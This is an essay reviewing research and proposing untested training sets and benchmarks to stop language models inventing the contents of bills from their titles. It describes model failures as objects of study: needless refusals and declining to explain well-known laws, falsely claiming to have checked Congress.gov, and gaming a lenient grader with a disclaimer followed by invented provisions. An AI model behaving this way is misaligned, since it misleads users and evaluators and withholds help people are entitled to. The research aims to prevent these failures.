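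Models seem to fail less at noticing a gap than at acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and then carried on. To correct this, they deduct points for the share of the reasoning that comes after the model first mentions the gap. If it does so in sentence 10 and stops at sentence 40, three quarters of its reasoning counts as waste. Training with this deduction improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a simple penalty on length.

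### Training on a single example

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, show how little training it can take to make a model act on a gap it has noticed. They used one problem, about the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the earlier rate. The training has three steps:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at the problem, with no special instructions.
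2. A frozen copy of the model receives the same problem with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information allows it and abstain if not. At each point in the 32 attempts, the copy supplies its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. An update moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities.

After ten rounds, the model behaves much as if it always had the instruction. The method needs neither correct answers nor labels showing which questions are answerable. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on 744 new questions in math, history and science.

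| Version of the model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Original with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on the same problem with the missing rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0% |

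The last row is the most informative. Adding one sentence made the problem solvable and the benefit disappeared, so the model must have learned from the gap in the problem. Li and Gu also read the model's working. The original model pointed out the gap in nearly four of five unanswerable cases, but then gave an unsupported answer in 42.7 percent of those. After training, that share fell to 4.5 percent.

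Training caused a few needless refusals and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers warn that refusals increase if training continues, especially on hard science questions, where a model's lack of knowledge resembles a missing premise. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse after training than its untrained version did with the instruction alone.

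The payphone problem is visibly missing a number, but "What does the Safer Ferries Act do?" is a complete question, and the gap is in what the model has learned. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method can't correct factual errors that neither copy of the model detects, and they suggest using a stronger teacher or retrieval for those. The method would therefore probably help most when an assistant has fetched a page that contains only the bill's name and sponsor, because the gap is then visible in the text.

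### A proposed training set for legislation

In this proposal, which has not been tested, a developer would write one question about a bill and pair it with four sets of documents, so that the right answer depends on the evidence and not on the wording of the question. The table uses the question "Does the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act change the training of school food workers?"

| Documents supplied | Right answer | Mistake to train away |
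|---|---|---|
| Enacted text | Yes, it adds food allergies to the training | Declining when the answer is there |
| Title alone | The name doesn't show this | Guessing from the subject |
| Text as introduced, with a record of later changes | Not in this version, which Congress later changed | Treating an old version as the law |
| Blank text | It has no provisions yet, as of the date on the copy | Filling the blank from the title |

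A program could assemble the first three rows for many bills from the government's bulk files. Blank bills are rarer, but Washington's HB 2167 provides a ready-made pair because it was blank at first and later became a bank tax. For other bills, the developer could write a blank version and change the bill's name and number in all four sets, so that the model doesn't learn something false about a real bill.

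Damani and colleagues' experiment is a partial precedent. They kept the questions the same but varied the evidence by removing paragraphs, and their model learned to adjust its confidence accordingly.

The training set should include titles that describe their bills well, such as the Price Rounding Act, and titles that mislead, such as the SAFE Act that would have widened access to guns. When the model has the full text, misleading titles are especially useful because a model that relies on the title will give the wrong answer, so the developer could include a higher proportion of them than real legislation has. When the model has only the title, the mix should match real legislation. Otherwise the model could learn that titles usually mean the opposite of what they suggest.

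TruthRL's three scores could apply to each claim in an answer instead of to the whole answer, with larger penalties for false claims about duties, dates and legal status. The grader would check every claim against the current official text, even if the model had seen only the title, so a model that correctly remembered the Defense of Marriage Act would earn points for describing it. The developer wouldn't need to sort bills in advance by what the model knows, which helps because that knowledge changes during training. When Wei and colleagues added such sorting to their three scores, the results didn't improve, which they attribute to the labels being fixed.

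The grader is a weak point. A program can check whether a figure or section number appears in the text, but only a person or another language model can judge a paraphrase. The model that graded abstentions in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. If a grader tends to accept plausible inventions, training will teach the model to produce more of them.

In some training runs, the model should have a search tool but no documents. It can earn points for finding the text and stating its provisions correctly, but none for abstaining without searching. A small bonus for opening the right version would also encourage the model to check bills that seem familiar. The bonus should depend on which document the model opens, because rewarding the number of searches could teach it to search aimlessly.

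Other runs should have a tool that fails, or no tool. Ravikumar describes research in which reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, even though the training used only math problems. A model might similarly claim to have checked Congress.gov when it hadn't. The developer can catch this by comparing the claim with the log, and should penalize it like any other false statement.

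### How the training could go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the model will refuse to discuss well-known laws. Three of the four rows in the table lead to an answer that reports no provision as in force, so a training set with equal numbers of each could teach the model to decline by habit. Full texts should make up at least half of the examples, and the title-only examples should include famous laws that the model can describe from memory. Li and Gu found that training on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems improved abstention less than the payphone problem did, but caused fewer than a third as many needless refusals.

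A model could also learn to recite a disclaimer and then invent provisions, as in "I haven't seen the text, but the act requires inspections every six months." AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it refrains from a direct answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. A careless grader using that definition for training might give this reply the neutral score for abstaining because of its opening words. Grading each claim prevents this, because the invented inspection requirement gets the same penalty with or without the disclaimer. The grader should also deduct something for "I haven't seen the text" when the text is in the conversation.

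The third danger is that a model can learn to spot the wording of unanswerable questions instead of checking whether it has the information to answer them. This is harder to notice because the model's scores can look excellent. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognize questions that a robot couldn't answer from what it had seen, and the share it caught rose from 26.9 to 83.3 percent. But the share stayed at 83.3 percent when random images replaced the real ones, and a version trained on text alone caught 86.1 percent. A simple classifier that used only the words did about as well. The model had learned to rely on word choice, because the people who wrote the unanswerable questions tended to use different words from those in the answerable ones.

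A model trained on questions about legislation could learn to rely on the style of a title when deciding whether to explain a law. If most title-only examples had slogans for names and most full-text examples had plain ones, the model might refuse to explain the Justice for All Act even when given its text, and confidently invent the contents of a plainly named bill when given only the title. Pairing every title with every kind of evidence should prevent this. The developer can check by training a simple classifier on the questions without the documents. If it predicts the right type of answer better than a constant guess would, the wording of the questions still contains a clue. Bill numbers could also be clues. If all the blank bills came from Washington State, the model could learn that a Washington bill number means an empty bill, so the training set would also need Washington bills with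 full texts.

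## Testing whether models invent the contents of bills

The obvious way to test whether training has stopped a model from inventing the contents of bills is to give it a bill's title, ask what the bill does, and compare the answer with the bill's text. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

Several existing tests come close to measuring whether models invent the contents of bills they know only by title. *Thomson* (2026) grades models' summaries of 3,269 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California, partly on whether they contain hallucinations, but the models get the full text of each bill. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) has GPT-4o sort congressional bills by policy topic, which doesn't show whether a model would invent provisions. *GPBam* (2026) asks models to recite a German legal provision from its number alone. *CLaw* (2025) tests recall of Chinese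 statutes, and models sometimes made up legal text and sometimes refused to quote publicly available laws. *ArxEval* (2025) uses titles, but of scientific papers. When models had to supply papers' permanent identifiers, only 17.75 percent were valid on average.

### Removing the right answer

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) comes closest to the test needed. It measures what models do when the right answer isn't available. Each question shows a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (the ruling for which later courts cite it) removed. The model has to pick the missing holding from five candidates.

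Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so that "none" became the right answer. The test covered six generative models, which write text, and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
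|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
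| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The published rates imply that Jev gave a wrong holding on about 18 percent of all questions and Gemini on about 19 percent, counting both questions that had a right holding and questions that did not. Jev looks the safest only on the second kind. It also declined far more questions that it could have answered than Gemini did.

Demir compares systems with a cost formula:

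cost = k × wrong citations + reviews

A review is a question that the system passes to a person even though the right holding was among the options. The number k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir illustrates with values of 1, 5 and 10 because nobody seems to have measured the real value for legal research.

The formula can be used to evaluate the study's idea of accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider picks the same option. On the questions set aside for this comparison, Gemini alone made 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 needless reviews per hundred. With the second model as a check, wrong citations fell to 9.4 and needless reviews rose to 12.7. If k is 1, the check raises the formula's total from 21.4 to 22.1. If k is 5, it lowers the total from 95.0 to 59.7. For an assistant answering questions about bills, a needless review would be sending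 a user to Congress.gov for something the assistant could have explained.

These error rates may not carry over to bills. The generative models were mostly small, inexpensive ones, and none was its developer's flagship. All of them could reply only with the letter of an option, and all except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting, ran at their lowest reasoning setting above zero. More reasoning might have helped, although AbstentionBench gives some reason to doubt it. Unlike an ordinary question about a bill, the test also offered "none" as a possible answer, which could lower the error rates, and five plausible wrong answers, which could raise them.

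Demir also tested whether a small model could learn caution from another model's probabilities. Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions, either to match Jev's probabilities or to give the correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
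| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |

After about 90 minutes of training on one graphics card, the version that copied Jev behaved almost exactly like it. The average gap between the copy's confidence and accuracy fell from 0.504 to 0.025. A developer could use the same method for questions about bills without preparing an answer key. But they would need a teacher that handles bills well, since the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

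When no holding was right, the untrained version picked a wrong one less often than Jev, but only because it chose "none" for most questions, whether or not a right holding was there. A test that counted only those wrong picks would have ranked it above Jev.

### Checking more than the final answer

A model can get the main claim about a bill right while inventing others. *LexAgentHallu* shows how common this is in AI agents that do legal work. Its 3,414 questions concern Chinese law, and its automated judge checks the agent's working as well as the final answer. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68 percent of the correct answers came with at least one legal error in the working, and 37 percent came with a procedural error, such as misreading a search result. A test that checked only whether a model knew a bill was pending could likewise miss many invented claims.

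Even the best system made at least one error in 89 percent of its attempts. The researchers had given the fixed-answer questions to six models, four times each, and kept only those that every model failed every time, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents err on ordinary legal questions. A test of how often assistants invent provisions should choose its bills at random within each category, without filtering out the easy ones.

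Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 models without search to name the cases that courts had cited in real opinions. No model scored above 7 out of 100. Twenty of the 21 models named a specific case or citation in more than 94 percent of their low-scoring answers. The prompt told them to list citations directly, which probably made them less likely to abstain. Adding an instruction to admit uncertainty reduced confident fabrication but didn't produce more correct citations.

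*LegalCiteBench* counts a citation as a miss if the court didn't use it, even if the case is real and relevant. A bill test would have the same problem if it compared answers with a summary. A model that correctly mentioned the milk act's allergy training would lose points if the summary left it out, so the grader should use the bill's full text.

### A proposed test for bill titles

The rest of this section describes a proposed test that nobody has run. It would use seven kinds of title, each tested with and without search.

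| Kind of title | Example | Good answer without search | Good answer with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known act | Defense of Marriage Act | Main provisions, from memory | Main provisions and what has happened to them since |
| Obscure bill | Price Rounding Act of 1989 | Probable subject, labeled as an inference | Provisions, with section numbers |
| Bill after the training cutoff | Common Cents Act (H.R. 10167) | Probable subject, with no claim about its status | Rounding is optional; law since November 20, 2026 |
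| Misleading title | An Act to Reduce Taxation | Taxation, with no claim about the direction | It raises the taxes it covers |
| Shared name | SAFE Act | A question about which one the user means | The matching measures, with numbers and dates |
| Blank bill | Washington's HB 2167 on April 12, 2019 | Probable subject only | "Nothing yet," with the date |
| Invented title | Safer Ferries Act | No confirmation that it exists | No record found, and where the model looked |

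The search runs should use a saved copy of the official records and news coverage, so that every model searches the same pages. The designers could check invented titles against a large document collection, as Jung and Gonen did with their made-up names, but they should also check legislative databases.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a useful method for material after the training cutoff. The researchers paired a provision's version from after the cutoff with the version just before it, and kept the pair only if a right, duty, deadline, amount or similar detail changed. They then wrote a question that only the newer version answers correctly. For the milk act, the question might be whether schools may offer nondairy drinks. Test designers would have to sort bills separately for each model, because a bill that is new to one model may be in another's training data.

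Most questions should be as open as a real user's, such as "What does the Price Rounding Act do?" Some should assume a provision, as in "How often does the Safer Ferries Act require inspections?" The test also needs questions with true assumptions, or a model could score well by rejecting every assumption. Alrajeh included both true and false assumptions when testing knowledge of data protection law. The models accepted a false pairing of article and subject in 19.2 percent of 52 responses, but they confirmed true pairings only 57.7 percent of the time.

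The grader would divide each answer into five fields: subject, direction of change, mechanism, figures and status. Each field would get one of four marks.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The official record supports the claim | The 1989 bill rounds totals to five cents |
| Wrong | The record contradicts the claim or contains nothing like it | The milk act pays for refrigerators |
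| Rightly left blank | The model had no good evidence and made no claim | No dollar figure for a blank tax bill |
| Needlessly left blank | The model could have answered but didn't | "I don't know what it changes," with the text open |

Separate marks would give more information than a single pass rate like the one from the Congressional Research Service's test of AI summaries. *LexKairos* (2026) already tests something like the status field by asking whether a version of a Chinese statute was in force at a given time.

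Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, use similar marks in a system that collects facts about battery experiments. The system isn't allowed to guess a battery's chemistry from a dataset's name. The model must supply a word-for-word quotation for every value, and a program rejects the value if the quotation isn't in the source. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish a wrong value from a value for something the source never mentions, and a bill test should record that difference too. Writing "90 days" when the bill sets a limit of 60 may be a misreading, while giving a deadline for a bill that has none is an invention. They don't report how accurate the system is.

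Without search, the grader has a harder time deciding whether a blank was needless, because it can't see whether the model could have filled in the field correctly. One solution is to ask the same question several more times in separate conversations and tell the model to guess. If the model usually gets the field right, it probably could have answered the first time, and the blank was needless. The grader should also count a blank as needless if the title gives the answer, as "Price Rounding" does for the subject.

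When the model can search, the grader should check what kind of source the model relied on. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim can cite a real source that doesn't justify it, and that a blog post can't support the same claims as a statute. A sponsor's press release can't support the same claims as a statute either.

The test would need a fairly large number of bills. With 100 invented titles, a measured invention rate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to tell two similar models apart. Increasing the number of titles to 400 would halve the margin.

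### Swapping the title

The test should also measure how much a bill's title alone changes an answer. The designers would give one bill two titles, one neutral and one promotional. For example, the text of the 1989 rounding bill could appear as both the Price Rounding Act and the Fair Change for Working Families Act.

When the model has the text, its description should be the same under both names. If it mentions help for low-income households only under the promotional name, the title has affected its reading of the bill. When the model has only the title, the two answers should differ, because a reader can infer the mechanism from "Price Rounding" but almost nothing from "Fair Change for Working Families." The test would then measure whether the model leaves more fields blank under the vaguer name or invents provisions such as tax credits to fill them.

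There is some evidence that names could have this effect. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different versions of the same Chinese news headline changed models' judgments of how misleading and how severe it was. The effect appeared in four model families from different developers. Judging a headline differs from describing a law, so the size of the effect on bills is unknown.

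The grader should score the two versions as a pair. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of how a question's wording affects answers in law, medicine and finance, found that a model with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency between wordings. Suppose a model describes 80 of 100 bills correctly under their neutral names and 80 under their promotional names. Its average is 80 percent, but it could have described as many as 80 bills correctly under both names, if it failed on the same 20 each time, or as few as 60, if it failed on a different 20 each time.

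Models' answers also vary for reasons unrelated to promotion, so the test needs a third version with another neutral name, such as the Cash Rounding Act. The effect of the promotional name would be only the variation beyond the difference between the two neutral names. Some of the bills should be newly written, because a model could recognize the text of a real bill and answer from memory. In the search runs, the designers would have to change the bill's name throughout the saved records.

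### Scoring answers and blanks

Models should not be ranked on this test by their number of right answers. Suppose three models each get 100 answerable items, and a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 3, and a blank scores zero.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 − (3 × 40) = −60 |
| Answers selectively | 46 | 4 | 50 | 46 − (3 × 4) = 34 |
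| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The guesser beats the selective model 60 to 46 when only right answers count, but it comes last with the penalty for wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.39 points per wrong answer puts the selective model ahead of the guesser.

On answerable items, this scoring is equivalent to Demir's formula. Since the number right is 100 minus the wrong answers and the blanks, a penalty of c gives

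score = 100 − (c + 1) × wrong − blanks

A penalty of 3 therefore corresponds to a k of 4. The designers could report scores for several penalties, as Demir does for different values of k. They could also give labeled guesses a smaller reward and a smaller penalty.

This scoring has a problem, because a model that always declines is useless but still beats the guesser. It does even better once the test includes unanswerable items, such as invented titles. Suppose there are 100 of these and a model earns a point for each one it leaves blank. The model that always declines gets all 100 points. If the selective model leaves 90 blank and invents 10 answers, it gets 60 points on these items and 94 overall, which is still less than the model that always declines.

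The simplest solution is to report the two results separately. The selective model would score 34 on answerable items and have an invention rate of 10 percent on unanswerable ones, while the model that always declines would get 0 on both. A model that has the full text should also lose points for needless blanks, since it has no good reason to decline. The test should also report results for well-known acts separately, to catch models that have become too cautious.

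### Errors in the grading

Thousands of answers with five fields each are too many for people to mark, so a language model would do most of the grading. *LexAgentHallu*'s automated judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9 percent of the decisions they checked. That is accurate enough to reveal large differences between models, but the judge's errors could easily hide small ones.

The grader's hardest task would be noticing when the bill doesn't address a claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 claims to check against them. The models wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of the claims that a decision contradicted, but 15.4 percent of those it didn't address. The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. An invented grant for school refrigerators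 is an unaddressed claim, because nothing in the milk act contradicts it.

Lenient grading can change a score considerably. If the grader accepted 6 of the guesser's 40 wrong answers, each would earn 1 point instead of losing 3, and the score would rise from −60 to −36.

Using several graders helps only if the designers combine their judgments well. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 4.7 percent of Demir and Canbaz's claims, so a majority vote would probably have been less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was wrong on about 3 percent. But there were only eight claims that all seven models got wrong. A person who reviewed every claim on which the graders disagreed would catch nearly all the errors, though there could be many such claims to review.

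Some disagreements are about what counts as support. In one of Demir and Canbaz's examples, a court decision mentions a violation of a numbered section of New York's traffic law. Most models accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section covers that offense, but the decision doesn't say so, and they count the models as wrong. Bills often refer to older statutes by section number, so a bill test should give the grader those statutes and accept claims that the bill and the statutes support together.

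A grader can also be too strict. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8 percent, and 76.1 percent of its flags were right. A grader like GPT-5 would catch more inventions but also penalize many accurate answers.

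Some of the false alarms happened because a record was missing. The excerpts included 132 correct citations that agents could not look up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as fabricated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0 percent. A grader that treated absence from Congress.gov as proof that a bill doesn't exist would make the same mistake with state bills. The grader should leave a claim out of the count when the available records aren't enough to confirm or refute it, as *NitiBench+* does when its collection of statutes isn't enough to judge a citation.

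The answer key can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues' agents found more than ten genuine citation errors in the original briefs, all written before lawyers had language models. The designers of a bill test should have people check a sample of the answer key and a sample of the grader's marks before trusting the results. The sample of marks should include fields marked right, because that is where a lenient grader's mistakes would be.

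### Leaked answers and changing records

Bills are public, so a model may have learned some of them in training. This doesn't undermine most of the test, because a model that remembers the Defense of Marriage Act should describe what the act did. The problem is the test itself leaking into training data. A later model trained on a published answer key could appear more careful when it has only learned that the Safer Ferries Act is invented. It could also learn the title without the explanation and start treating the act as real.

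Demir's study tested how much models rely on memory. Given only the citation of a case, without the passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But replacing every case name and citation in the passages with fictitious ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The models had memorized much of the case law but mostly didn't need it to answer. The title swap could test reliance on memory for bills too. If a model describes a text correctly under its real name but poorly under another neutral name, it was probably relying on memory.

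The designers should publish some examples, keep most of the items private, and write new invented titles for each round. They should leave the answer key out of the saved pages so that a model can't find it by searching. Bills introduced after a model's cutoff protect best against leakage, but only until the next model comes out.

The records will also change after the designers write the test. HB 2167 went from a blank bill to a bank tax within three weeks of its introduction, and a member of Congress could introduce a real Safer Ferries Act at any time. Every entry in the answer key therefore needs a date and a version, and if the date affects the answer, the question should include it. The saved records keep the answers stable. If the designers also run the test on the live web, which would be closer to what users experience, they should recheck the key that day.

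Testers should also be careful with announcements of future events. *When Congress Hallucinates*, by a former congressional staffer, marcidale, describes a Google AI answer that wrongly said a House hearing on public access to legislative data had taken place, and cited Congress.gov and other trustworthy sources. The writer says that the AI didn't make the hearing up, so it may have read a notice for a hearing that the House then canceled or postponed. Testers who compiled an answer key from such a notice would have marked the false answer correct.
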